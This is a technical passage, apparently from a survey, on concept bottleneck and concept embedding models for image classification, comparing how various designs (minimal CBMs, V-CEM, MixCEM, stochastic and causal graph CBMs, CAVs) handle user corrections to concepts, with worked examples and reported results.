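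When the researchers scaled down the responses of the model without L_mono so that both models caused equal harm, the two had nearly the same average results. For single corrections, then, L_mono achieved little on average that scaling couldn't. The two models still differed internally, as their weights for the same concept often pointed in quite different directions.

One possible reason is that L_mono penalises harm on each photograph separately. A correction that helps 90 photographs and hurts 10 is useful on average, but the penalty counts only the 10. In the models trained with L_mono, 83 percent of the remaining penalty on the training images came from steps that lowered the average loss. The easiest way to reduce the penalty may be to weaken corrections that mostly help. Smaller weights on L_mono avoided the higher loss during partial correction, but most of the reduction in harm was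 lost. A weight of 3 achieved only 28 percent of the reduction achieved with the reported weight of 100.

*When Lower Harm Misleads* also compared IntCEM with a matching CEM. On CUB, IntCEM had 12.6 percentage points fewer harmful orders but a higher loss during partial correction, mostly because it started from worse predictions. On breast ultrasound images, its loss after corrections was much lower than the CEM's, but most of that gap existed before any correction. These results don't overturn those of *Learning to Receive Help*, which measured accuracy instead of loss and also trained the image network, whereas the CUB comparison used frozen image features. But they suggest that some of the apparent effect of intervention training, good or bad, comes from the model's starting predictions.

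The ultrasound images provide the most direct evidence about harm in CEMs. The researchers trained one set of models on the average loss over possible corrections and another on the worst loss for each image, then gave both the same starting predictions. Worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 combinations of training and test data, but it always reduced useful gain by more. On one dataset, harm fell by 0.039 and useful gain by 0.073.

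These models predicted concepts poorly. On that same dataset, always guessing the most common value would have been more accurate for every feature. The extra loss from worst-case training came from images whose concepts the models predicted badly or only moderately well. On images whose concepts they predicted mostly correctly, worst-case training made no clear difference to the loss after correction.

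A simpler option is to train on the ordinary loss with some concepts corrected, which is close to what RandInt does. On CUB, this lowered the loss during partial correction by 0.005 to 0.007 but didn't reduce measured harm. For a birder who wants the right species after two or three corrections, the lower loss probably matters more than a reduction in measured harm.

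## Designs that tie the embedding to the label

L_int and L_mono change the training loss but leave the unnamed part of each concept's representation in place. Other researchers have changed the model itself so that the concept label determines more of the representation. Some of their designs delete the unnamed part, while others discard it only when a user corrects the concept or the model is unsure. Two more designs name parts of it or keep it out of the final calculation.

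### Penalising whatever the label doesn't explain

The usual concept loss requires the representation to predict the label. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* adds the reverse requirement, that the label should predict the representation. If two photographs show a black bill, the encoder should represent "black bill" the same way for both. The paper calls a model trained this way a minimal CBM.

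The quantity to reduce is I(Z_i; X | C_i), the information about the photograph X that the representation Z_i contains beyond the true label C_i. Nobody can compute this directly for a neural network, so the researchers penalise an upper bound. They give each concept value a fixed target t, which is 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". The encoder outputs a number f_i(x), and the model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to get z_i. The bound for one photograph is then

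½ (f_i(x) − t_i)².

In practice, the training loss uses the squared distance between the noisy number and its target:

L = L_y + β Σ_i L_c,i + γ Σ_i (z_i − t_i)².

Here L_y is the answer error, L_c,i is the error on concept i, and β and γ are weights. An ordinary CBM's loss has only the first two terms.

In an earlier example, joint training could separate two kinds of black-billed bird by giving them logits of 2.9 and 4.6. In a minimal CBM, the bound is 0.005 for the logit of 2.9 and 1.28 for the logit of 4.6, so training pulls the larger logit towards 3. The noise also makes it hard for the label predictor to use any small difference that remains.

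Fixed targets also determine what value a correction should insert. To mark the bill as black, the program sets the number to 3 or samples it from the noise distribution around 3. If training has worked, that value is typical of a black-billed bird, which the percentile rule couldn't guarantee. For a concept with several possible values, such as bill colour, the target is a short vector with 3 in the position of the right colour and 0 elsewhere, so one correction sets the whole colour.

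The next table shows the drawbacks of this approach. Leakage is the uncertainty reduction ratio for unlisted facts that help with the task, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | Shapes3D leakage | Shapes3D accuracy | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 77.6 |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 10.7 | 92.7 | 2.5 | 100.0 | 78.3 |
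| Minimal CBM, medium γ | 6.7 | 46.0 | 0.2 | 32.2 | 77.4 |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 | 73.5 |

On MPI3D, the strongest penalty cuts accuracy to 24.9 percent, about the same as models with hard concept values. The paper argues that this drop should not count against the model because it shows that predictions rely less on information outside the listed concepts. That is reasonable if every answer should follow from the concepts. But the model is wrong about three times out of four, and correcting its concepts barely helps because they contain so little information about the shape.

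The Shapes3D result at low γ suggests that the leakage score can miss some leakage. The score fell to 2.5 percent, yet the model still identified every shape, while models with hard concept values identified about 30 percent. The score measures information about the colours of the floor and walls, so a model can apparently pass on the shape without revealing much about either colour.

The penalty also worked less well on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty reduced the ratio only from 18.5 to 17.6 percent, and the paper acknowledges that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot. The label therefore fixes the representation in the artificial datasets but only partly in photographs.

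The researchers tested corrections on CIFAR-10, CUB and the animal photographs in AwA2, choosing concepts at random or starting with the least confident predictions. An ordinary CBM's error sometimes rose as they corrected more concepts. Minimal CBMs with a low or medium penalty gave the best results overall, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. A stronger penalty made corrections more effective only when there were many of them. A birder who corrects two or three concepts would therefore gain little from the stronger penalty, and would start with a less accurate model. On AwA2, all the methods performed almost equally.

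The paper suggests that a later version could store the useful leftover information in a separate variable. This would probably restore the lost accuracy, but it would also make the model a kind of hybrid CBM, which might need a loss such as L_int to respond to corrections.

### A penalty on all information from the photograph

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise the total information that the representation contains about the photograph. The encoder computes Z from the photograph alone, so this total splits into two parts:

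I(X; Z) = I(C; Z) + I(X; Z | C).

The first part is information about the concept, which a developer wants to keep. A minimal CBM penalises only the second part, the excess. Because Galliamov and colleagues penalise the sum, they need other terms in the loss to protect the concept information, and one of these rewards information about the answer. The loss can therefore both reward and penalise extra information that helps identify the species, so the method is better suited to removing irrelevant detail than to making the label determine the representation.

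Developers can add the penalty to many existing models without changing their architecture. On CUB, the penalty raised the accuracy of a soft, jointly trained CBM from 70.8 to 72.7 percent and that of IntCEM from 75.9 to 77.8 percent. Leakage, measured by the oracle impurity score, fell from 4.69 to 2.01 in the CBM and from 8.74 to 6.15 in IntCEM, so the embedding model with the penalty still leaked more than the scalar model without it.

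Corrections also became more effective. The CBM's accuracy, averaged over different numbers of corrected concept groups, rose from 54.4 to 65.6 percent, and it improved steadily with each correction instead of dipping partway. The researchers tried six strengths of the penalty and found no clear pattern, so how much of the benefit comes from the compression itself is uncertain.

### Replacing the whole vector

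V-CEM, the model De Santis proposes, lets the vector carry information about the photograph until someone corrects the concept. For each concept, it learns two average vectors, μ⁺ for "present" and μ⁻ for "absent". The encoder takes the photograph and the concept value and outputs a normal distribution with mean μ̂ and spread σ, from which the model draws the concept's vector. A penalty pulls this distribution towards a standard one centred on μ⁺ or μ⁻:

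½ [ ‖μ̂ − μ‖² + Σ (σ² − 1 − log σ²) ],

where μ is whichever average vector matches the concept value and the sum runs over the vector's coordinates. The first term is the minimal CBM's squared distance, extended to a vector. De Santis gives the penalty a weight of only 0.05, which leaves the vectors free to vary between photographs. With a weight of 0, the model behaves like a CEM, and as the weight grows it behaves more like a scalar CBM.

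To correct a concept, the program replaces its vector with μ⁺ or μ⁻. With a linear label predictor, "black bill" would add the same amount to a species' score in every corrected photograph, unlike in a CEM.

V-CEM and ProbCBM both insert fixed vectors, but only V-CEM learns the concepts and the task together, which may help explain why it is more accurate than ProbCBM before any corrections. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, V-CEM was right 73.1 percent of the time, a CEM 69.8 percent and ProbCBM 27.3 percent. On a CelebA task with seven facial attributes as concepts and three others to predict, V-CEM and the CEM both reached 64.5 percent, while two scalar CBMs reached about 50 percent.

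The CelebA result suggests that V-CEM's vectors contain information beyond the seven attributes. De Santis also measured how tightly the vectors cluster by concept value, using a score that is 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. V-CEM's vectors scored 0.98 when the task was to tell odd from even digits, where the concepts determine the answer. Their lowest score was 0.41 on CelebA, where extra information was most useful. The CEM's vectors scored 0.65 and 0.32 on the same two tasks.

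That information disappears when a user corrects the concept. If a user set all seven attributes, V-CEM, like ProbCBM, could no longer distinguish a wavy-haired face from a straight-haired one with the same seven values. Yet wavy hair is one of the attributes it has to predict. The experiments did not show this loss clearly because De Santis corrected only wrong concepts. At 83 percent concept accuracy, an average face has just over one wrong attribute out of seven, so most of its vectors stay unchanged.

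### Why corrections fail on unfamiliar photographs

Replacing the whole vector is most useful when the model predicts a concept wrongly from the photograph. If the photograph is unlike those in the training data, the c⁺ that a CEM computes from it may be unusual too.

Suppose a species gives weights of 1 and 3 to the two coordinates of the "black bill" vector. For a clear photograph, c⁺ is (2, 1), which adds 2 + 3 = 5 to the species' total. Specks of noise change c⁺ to (2, −1), which adds 2 − 3 = −1. The birder can still see the black bill and sets the score to 1, but this selects the damaged vector. The same can happen with every other concept, so the answer may be wrong even after the birder sets all 112 scores correctly.

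Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues call this failure leakage poisoning (*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, 2025). They found that a CEM's vectors for noisy bird photographs differed visibly from those for clean ones, even after they corrected every concept. In a scalar CBM, by contrast, corrections replace the damaged numbers with constants, so its accuracy on clean and noisy photographs converges as the user corrects more concepts.

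Bounded intervenability is a proposed minimum standard for corrections. After a user supplies some concept values, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that knows only those values. In the earlier example with four species, "black bill" alone allows 50 percent accuracy. A CEM that scored below 50 percent on noisy photographs after that correction would do worse than a program that ignored the photographs.

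De Santis tested this kind of failure by mixing inputs with increasing amounts of random noise and correcting wrong concepts. The CEM barely responded to the corrections, while V-CEM responded about as well as scalar CBMs. V-CEM also responded better than ProbCBM on every dataset except a set of film reviews. V-CEM and ProbCBM both insert fixed vectors, so fixed vectors alone can't explain V-CEM's advantage over ProbCBM. Random noise was the only kind of unfamiliar input in these tests.

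### Keeping the extra information when the model is confident

Discarding the extra information on every correction is wasteful if the photograph is clear and the concept list is short. MixCEM, the model that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, tries to discard it only when it is likely to be misleading. Each concept has two global vectors, c̄⁺ and c̄⁻, that are the same for every photograph. The network also computes two residual vectors, r⁺(x) and r⁻(x), from the photograph. The model adds them together:

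c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) r⁺(x)

c⁻ = c̄⁻ + (1 − H(p)) r⁻(x)

Here p is the model's own concept score and H(p) is its entropy in bits, which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The factor 1 − H(p) is a gate that lets through 92 percent of the residual at a score of 0.99, 11 percent at 0.31 (the score for the cuckoo's half-hidden bill), and nothing at 0.5. The design relies on the observation that concept scores tend to be less certain for noisy photographs. After training, the researchers can also recalibrate the scores to better reflect the model's uncertainty.

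The model then mixes c⁺ and c⁻ as a CEM does, and a correction again selects one of them. With a linear label predictor, changing the score from p to v changes a species' total by

(v − p) w·[ (c̄⁺ − c̄⁻) + (1 − H(p)) (r⁺(x) − r⁻(x)) ],

where w is the list of weights that the species gives to this concept. The first difference in the square brackets is the same for every photograph and the second is not. A correction is therefore most predictable when the model was unsure about the concept, and behaves more like a correction in a CEM when the model was confident.

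This is a weakness when the model is confidently wrong. If it gives a clearly black bill a score of 0.01, the gate lets through 92 percent of the residual, and the birder's correction doesn't close the gate. Unfamiliar photographs often lower a network's confidence, but not always.

MixCEM's training loss includes an extra term for the model's answer when it uses only the global vectors and the true concept values. This term forces the global vectors to contain as much information about the species as the concepts allow. L_int also trains the fully corrected model, but keeps the residual. MixCEM's extra term seems to matter a great deal, since the model still responded well to corrections when the researchers removed the concept loss but kept this term. Training also uses RandInt and removes residuals at random, so that the label predictor learns to work without them. To make a prediction,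 MixCEM averages 50 versions of the calculation, each with different residuals removed.

Before any corrections, the models classified these percentages of clean test photographs correctly:

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 of 85 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar CBM | 71.0 | 56.5 | 76.3 |
| ProbCBM | 68.2 | 60.6 | 67.1 |
| CEM | 76.7 | 74.4 | 90.1 |
| IntCEM | 73.3 | 72.6 | 88.7 |
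| MixCEM | 76.5 | 74.5 | 88.7 |

MixCEM was nearly as accurate as a CEM even with short concept lists, but it predicted concepts slightly less well on most datasets. On clean photographs it responded to corrections at least as well as IntCEM, which takes longer to train.

### How corrections worked under noise and changed backgrounds

For their main test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added black and white specks to the test photographs. In the CUB test with 22 concepts, corrupting 5 percent of the pixels reduced accuracy before corrections from more than 74 percent for both models on clean photographs to 29.7 percent for MixCEM and 24.1 percent for the CEM.

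Corrections then helped MixCEM much more than the other embedding models. The gap was largest on AwA2 with nine concepts, where the researchers report an improvement of up to about 48 percent over the CEM and 41 percent over IntCEM. The researchers also estimated a minimum standard for corrections, using a network that received only the corrected concepts. Among the models that perform well with short concept lists, only MixCEM usually met this standard. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, perhaps because the concept labels in those datasets are unreliable. The researchers report similar advantages for blurred, shrunken and distorted images.

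When all the listed concepts were corrected, MixCEM sometimes exceeded the minimum on noisy images, so its residuals must still have contributed useful information. But it did not always match its accuracy on clean images, and corrections are unreliable if the noise also hides a concept from the expert.

A different test uses TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which Koh and colleagues gave each species its own type of background during training and a different one during testing. Yellow-headed blackbirds, for example, appear in front of aircraft carriers in training and in saunas in testing. An embedding can store the background because it helps identify the species in training, but that information becomes misleading in testing.

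With the short concept list and all its concepts corrected, MixCEM was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than IntCEM on images with changed backgrounds. But with the full list and no corrections, ProbCBM did better than MixCEM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that fixed vectors help because they can't carry information about the background. MixCEM's gate offers less protection against this information, since a model can predict with high confidence that a bill is black while the residual encodes an aircraft carrier in the background.

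### Giving parts of the vector names

*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* treats some of the extra information as concepts that nobody has labelled yet. A CEM trained with the concept "contains vegetables" may also encode onions and carrots in that concept's vector. If developers can find these sub-concepts, they can give each one a score that a user can change.

Concept Splitting starts with a trained CEM. It collects the vectors for one concept and separates those where the model predicts "present" from those where it predicts "absent". For each group, it then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature is a possible sub-concept, and the images that activate it become its positive examples. A person can decide what the feature means by looking at the images that activate it most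 strongly.

Developers then train a new model, a hierarchical CEM (HiCEM), on both the original labels and the discovered ones. Each sub-concept j has its own vector c_j and score p_j, and the vector for "vegetables present" is

c⁺ = Σ_j p_j c_j.

The score for the main concept is ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻), where p⁺ is the highest score among the sub-concepts of "present" and p⁻ is the highest among those of "absent". If p⁺ is 0.8 and p⁻ is 0.3, the score for "contains vegetables" is 0.75.

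When a user marks "onions" as absent, the onion score becomes 0. If the user marks "onions" as present instead, the score becomes 1, the scores for the other vegetables become 0, and the main concept, "contains vegetables", is also marked as present. The main concept's vector then becomes the onion vector. Setting the other scores to 0 makes sense if only one sub-concept can be present, but a kitchen can contain both onions and carrots. Confirming the onions would set the carrot score to 0 even if the model had detected the carrots correctly.

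The formula for c⁺ could also weaken corrections to the main concept. If the model missed the vegetables and gave every sub-concept a score of 0.05, marking "contains vegetables" as present would select a vector made of only 5 percent of each sub-concept's vector. This did not seem to matter in the experiments, where corrections to the main concepts worked as well as in a CEM.

Some corrections to the discovered sub-concepts improved accuracy, while others had no effect or reduced it very slightly. On CUB and a set of artificial kitchen images, the corrections helped HiCEM more than they helped a CEM with the same concepts in a flat list. Before corrections, HiCEM's accuracy was at most about two percentage points below a CEM's.

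The reliability of the names is less clear. On most datasets, the researchers matched the discovered features to a withheld list of known concepts and left out features that matched none of them well. The remaining sub-concepts were easy to predict, with an average AUC between 0.85 and 0.93, but a developer without such a list could not make this selection. On ImageNet, the researchers used a vision-language model to name features and asked 20 people to judge the results. Participants agreed that a sub-concept was an example of its parent, or the same thing, 67.9 percent of the time. They agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for random images.

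Even if the name is correct, the onion vector still has unnamed coordinates, so correcting "onions" can affect different images differently, as in a CEM.

### Letting the vectors choose a rule

The Deep Concept Reasoner, from *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, builds its logical rules with two small networks for each species. The first maps a concept's vector to a role, which is 1 if the rule needs the concept to be present and 0 if the rule needs it to be absent. The second maps the same vector to a relevance, which is 1 if the concept belongs in the rule and 0 otherwise. Training makes concepts compete for relevance, which keeps the rules short.

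When roles and relevances are exactly 0 or 1, a concept that must be present contributes its score, one that must be absent contributes 1 minus its score, and an irrelevant one contributes 1. The result for the species is the lowest of these numbers.

Suppose the rule for the black-billed cuckoo is "black bill and not yellow bill", and the scores are 0.31 for "black bill" and 0.05 for "yellow bill". The two parts contribute 0.31 and 0.95, and the result is the smaller of these, 0.31. If the birder sets "black bill" to 1, the result rises to 0.95. Setting "yellow bill" to 0 first would have changed nothing, because the "black bill" score would still have been the smaller value. The birder can see this from the rule and the scores, but could not see why a correction had no effect in a CEM.

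That prediction is reliable only if the rule stays the same. The networks for role and relevance take the concept's vector as input, and in a CEM this vector depends on the score. If the program recomputes the vector after the correction, the rule may change too. The new rule could leave out "black bill", and the birder's edit would then not have the predicted effect. Keeping the original rule makes the effect predictable, but that rule came from vectors the model computed when it still had the concept wrong.

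Even if a rule is fixed once chosen, the choice of rule can decide the answer. If the vectors already encode both the species and the concept scores, the network can make the rule for its favoured species true by requiring every present concept to be present and every absent one to be absent. It can make the rules for all other species false by requiring the opposite. The model could then name any species from any set of clear concept scores, and each answer would come with a readable rule that fits. Editing "black bill" would reliably change the result, but the direction of the change would depend on the rule chosen for that photograph.

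A user can look for this problem by comparing rules across photographs. The paper combines the rules for each class from all the training examples into one "or" statement. If the statement for a cuckoo includes two rules that differ only in that one says "black bill" and the other says "not black bill", bill colour doesn't constrain the answer. But different rules aren't always suspicious. When the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present, the model needs a separate rule for each concept appearing without the other.

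The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 25 percent over other interpretable concept-based models, and finds that the learned rules match the correct ones in tests where those are known. This is good evidence that the networks can learn sensible rules, but it doesn't show that they do so on tasks where nobody knows the right rule.

*CLMN* (2025), which uses similar role and relevance networks in language models, warns that a classifier based only on the rules would perform badly because it doesn't make full use of the feature vectors. If a developer also gives the classifier those vectors to improve performance, the rule alone no longer determines the answer, so a user can't predict the effect of an edit from it.

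## Passing a correction on to related concepts

In most designs described so far, correcting "black wing" leaves the model's other concepts unchanged. If "white wing" had a score of 0.9, setting only "black wing" to 1 gives the label predictor high scores for both colours, a combination that may never have appeared in training. Correcting all the wing colours together, as Koh and colleagues did, avoids this but doesn't update the tail colour, even though a bird with black wings often has a black tail too.

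### Reporting a fact or forcing a value

Whether the tail score should change depends on what the user means by the edit. Suppose 20 percent of a clinic's patients smoke, and half of the smokers and a tenth of the non-smokers have a cough. A doctor who learns that a patient coughs should raise the probability that the patient smokes from 20 to 56 percent. This is conditioning on a fact, written P(smoker | cough). If the doctor instead made the patient cough with pepper, the probability, now written P(smoker | do(cough)), would stay at 20 percent. The "do" means that someone forced the value from outside.

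A birder who corrects a wrong wing score is reporting a fact that is also evidence about the tail, so leaving the tail score unchanged ignores that evidence. But when someone asks a "what if" question about the wing, changing the tail at the same time would confuse the result. Requiring everything else to stay the same therefore suits "what if" questions better than corrections.

### Concept scores that share a distribution

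*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) presents a model designed to pass a user's correction of one concept on to related concepts. In the paper's example, when a user tells the model that a yellow warbler's main colour is yellow, the score for "yellow crown" should also rise, because the species is yellow all over.

A stochastic CBM treats the concept logits for a photograph as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution. The encoder predicts a mean for each logit. The model also has a covariance for each pair of logits, which is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The covariances can be the same for all photographs or vary between them. To make a prediction, the model draws 100 sets of logits, converts them to zeros and ones, runs the label predictor on each set, and averages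 the outputs.

Let S be the concepts that the user corrects and T the others. If the user's values set the logits in S to η_S′, the means of the others become

μ̄_T = μ_T + Σ_TS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η_S′ − μ_S),

where μ holds the predicted means and Σ the covariances. Suppose "black wing" and "black tail" both have a mean of −1 and a variance of 4, and their covariance is 2. Setting the wing logit to 3 moves the tail's mean to

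−1 + (2/4) × (3 − (−1)) = 1.

The sigmoid of the tail's mean rises from 0.27 to 0.73, so the model now predicts a black tail. The tail's variance falls from 4 to 3 because correcting "black wing" removes some of the uncertainty about the tail. If "white wing" also starts with a mean of −1 but has a covariance of −2 with "black wing", its mean falls to −3 and its sigmoid to 0.05.

The updated score still depends on the evidence in the photograph. If the tail is plainly white and its logit has a mean of −6, the same correction raises the mean only to −4, which gives a score of 0.02.

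The size of the update depends on the logit the program inserts, and the percentile rule can push the update in the wrong direction. Suppose the encoder already gives the wing a logit of 4 and the 95th percentile is 3. Marking the wing as black lowers its logit by 1 and the tail's mean by 0.5, so confirming a black wing counts as evidence against a black tail. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead search a 99 percent confidence region around the predicted means for the logits that best fit the user's values, and let each logit move only toward the user's value. On CUB, corrections worked better with this rule.

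For a single correction, their rule moves the logit by 2.58 standard deviations. In the example, the wing logit would go from −1 to 4.15. The shift is the same whether the model scored the wing at 0.01 or 0.99, so confirming a confident prediction changes the tail logit as much as overturning a mistake does.

Both rules also insert a single logit for "black wing", so the earlier objection from Bayes' rule applies to them. Averaging over all the logits a black wing could have under the model's assumptions gives the tail a mean logit of about −0.2, or a score of 0.45 instead of 0.73.

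Even so, the method worked well in tests. Before any corrections, a stochastic CBM identified 69.9 percent of the CUB birds correctly, against 67.7 percent for a hard CBM and 69.6 percent for a CEM. With corrections, its accuracy rose faster than theirs, especially over the first few. An autoregressive CBM, which predicts each concept from the ones before it, matched or overtook the stochastic CBM only when most concepts had been set, and took 15 times as long to run. The CEM responded less well to corrections, but the researchers had trained it without RandInt, which put it at a disadvantage.

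Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, provide a cleaner comparison. They froze a finished CBM and trained only an added set of covariances. Accuracy on CUB before corrections rose from 67.4 to 68.4 percent, and average accuracy over the intervention curve rose from 95.5 to 96.8 percent. Because the two models share an encoder and label predictor, the covariances must account for the gain. Training them took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours for a full stochastic CBM. A user can also switch them off to restore the original model, which would be useful for "what if" questions.

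CUB is a favourable test for this approach because its concept labels describe the species, so one correction can settle every concept on which two candidate species differ.

### Updating the residual as well

A stochastic CBM with a short concept list needs a residual to stay accurate, but the residual may be out of date once a user changes a concept, as in Theorem 1 of Verghese and colleagues. The residual stochastic CBM of Marcou and colleagues therefore models the concepts and the residual with a joint normal distribution.

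The residual usually consists of 20 unlabelled binary values, each with its own logit. A correction updates these logits by the same formula as those of the other concepts. If the tail in the example were a residual value, its mean would also move from −1 to 1. Training includes L_int, the loss for the fully corrected model. The program computes this loss after updating the residual.

The researchers measured accuracy before corrections with short concept lists:

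| Model | CUB, 22 concepts (%) | AwA2, 9 concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| Stochastic CBM | 49.0 | 68.4 |
| CEM | 64.8 | 91.9 |
| Residual stochastic CBM without L_int | 64.4 | 91.9 |
| Residual stochastic CBM with L_int | 68.2 | 91.8 |
| Linear predictor given the true concepts | 84.9 | 76.2 |

With all 22 CUB concepts corrected, the residual model trained with L_int exceeded 90 percent accuracy. The linear predictor achieved less from the true concept values, so the residual was still contributing information. After only a few corrections, the model was more accurate than the CEM.

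The experiments didn't include a version that kept the residual fixed, so it is unclear how much of this comes from updating the residual. Updating was not enough by itself, since the version with 500 residual values still needed L_int to respond to corrections. Marcou and colleagues point to one possible weakness. A concept and a residual value may rise and fall together from one photograph to the next because the encoder predicts both means from the image. But the formula uses only their covariance within a single photograph, and if that is close to zero, the correction barely moves the residual.

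On AwA2, concept predictions became slightly less accurate after the first corrections, then recovered. The ordinary stochastic CBM showed a similar drop with the full concept list. Every supplied value was true, so the drop must have come from the updates to other concepts or from the percentile values that the program inserted.

### Filling in concepts from learned vectors

Related concepts such as "grey wing" and "grey tail" ought to have similar vectors, so the vectors might show which concepts belong together. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) tested this in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*. For each uncorrected concept, their program finds the corrected concepts with the nearest vectors and averages their true values. If the nearest two to "grey tail" are "grey wing" and "grey back", and the bird has a grey wing but not a grey back, the program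 sets "grey tail" to 0.5.

The effect on accuracy depends on where the vectors come from. One set came directly from the labels, with a 1 or 0 for every training photograph, so concepts that often occur together have similar vectors. On CUB, these label vectors improved a CEM's accuracy when the user had set between 20 and 80 percent of the concept groups. Accuracy fell by as much as 10 percent with vectors averaged from the CEM's own embeddings or with concept activation vectors, which are directions in an ordinary network's hidden space.

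Even on coloured digits, where each digit always had the same colour, only 87 percent of the concepts had their true partner as their nearest neighbour among the CEM's vectors. CEM embeddings leak information about other concepts, but the distances between them are evidently a poor guide to which concepts occur together, and simple counts from the labels worked better.

Even with good vectors, this method is cruder than a stochastic CBM. It replaces the model's prediction with the average, so it could label a plainly white tail grey because the wing and back are grey.

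### Passing a correction along a graph

*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero et al., 2025) connects the concepts and the answer with arrows, which the model learns during training. The model predicts each item from its parents (the items that point to it) and information from the photograph. As in a CEM, each parent passes on a mixture of two vectors, and a correction selects one of them. The model then recomputes everything downstream. On the CelebA faces, seven corrections raised accuracy on the uncorrected items by about 15 percentage points. A CBM and a CEM needed corrections to all the concepts to gain as much.

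Corrections pass only in the direction of the arrows between concepts. If an arrow runs from "smoker" to "cough", correcting "smoker" updates "cough", but correcting "cough" leaves "smoker" unchanged. This is right when the correction forces a concept to take a value. But when a doctor corrects "cough" to report a fact about the patient, the correction is also evidence about "smoker", which a stochastic CBM would use and this approach ignores.

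The arrows describe how the model computes its answer, which may differ from cause and effect in the world. Dominici and colleagues give the example of a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and then heart attacks from smoking, although smoking causes lung cancer.

Unlike other designs, the graph guarantees that a user can block the effect of changing a concept by fixing the value of every item that concept points to. In all four datasets, changing the concept then had no effect on the answer. The same procedure on CBMs and CEMs left between 98 and 106 percent of the original effect. The guarantee covers only the edited value. Each item also receives information directly from the photograph, so the vector for a fixed item may still contain some information about the blocked concept.

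In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) want the arrows between concepts to match real causes. They argue that stochastic CBMs and learned concept graphs capture only associations, so a correction can spread between concepts that are related only by coincidence in the training data. Their method finds candidate links statistically, then uses a language model with access to reference documents to set each link's direction or remove it. On artificial data with known graphs, the method made 1 error on a graph with 8 links and 22 errors on one with 66.

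The researchers tested the benefit on digits with misleading colours. All odd digits were green in training, but all even digits were green in testing. At first, every model failed to tell odd from even. After the researchers supplied the true digit, their model improved the most, to about 90 percent accuracy, because it had removed the link between colour and parity.

Users can also draw the graph themselves. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lets them mark concepts as mutually exclusive. The scores in such a group always add up to 1, so raising the score for "black wing" lowers the scores for the other wing colours. This works only if the user knows the relations and the concepts fit them. Wing colours may not fit, since a bird can have both black and white on its wings. Ready-made hierarchies may not cover all the concepts. *Hyperbolic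 Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used the dictionary database WordNet to pass on corrections in an existing CBM, but WordNet contained only 101 of one dataset's 613 concepts, and the researchers measured no benefit.

### When an update spreads a mistake

If a birder mistakes a shadow for a black wing, a plain CBM ends up with one wrong concept. The stochastic CBM in the earlier example also raises "black tail" from 0.27 to 0.73, so it may end up with two wrong concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues measured how imperfect corrections affect accuracy on a set of artificial robots. A scalar CBM was right 83.9 percent of the time before corrections. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised this to 95.2 percent with perfect corrections, 89.8 percent with an expert's corrections and 84.7 percent with a language model's. That CBM doesn't pass corrections on to related concepts, so these figures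 include only the direct effect of the mistakes.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't yet account for a user's uncertainty. One option would be to let a hesitant birder enter a smaller logit. Setting the wing to 1 instead of 3 would move the tail's mean only to 0, which corresponds to a score of 0.5.

True corrections can also mislead if the usual pattern doesn't hold. In a region where black-winged birds have white tails, each correct report about a wing would push the tail score the wrong way. The birder can fix this by correcting the tail as well, but then the update adds work instead of saving it.

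### Choosing which concept to correct first

A common policy is to ask the user about the concept whose score is closest to 0.5. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that all the models improved more slowly when the order was random, and the gap was large for stochastic CBMs on CUB. But under the 0.5 policy, the user corrects confident mistakes late. If a bird has a black bill and the model gives that concept a score of 0.01, the user would be asked about it near the end, even if that correction alone would be enough to identify the species.

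A graph can shorten the list of concepts to correct, because only concepts with a path to the answer can affect it. IntCEM instead learns during training what order to correct concepts in. In a stochastic CBM, the order affects how quickly the answer improves but not the final answer. The formula uses all the corrected logits together, so correcting the wing before the tail gives the same result as correcting the tail first.

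## Moving a hidden state along a concept direction

The hidden state of an ordinary network is a list of unnamed numbers, with no concept score to overwrite. To edit a concept, researchers must first work out, after training, how the hidden state represents it. They usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, so that moving the state one way makes it "more striped" and moving it the other way makes it less so.

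### From example pictures to a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction that a user can fit from examples. To define "striped", the user collects perhaps only 30 pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. Without changing the trained network, a program runs both sets through it, records the hidden states at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

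The vector captures whatever the examples have in common. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. Such sorting can reveal what a network associates with CEOs, but a user who moved a hidden state along this direction might add suits and ties.

The paper uses CAVs to measure how much a concept matters to a class. If h_k is the network's score for class k, z the hidden state for picture x and v the CAV scaled to length 1, the sensitivity is

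S_k(x) = ∇h_k(z)·v.

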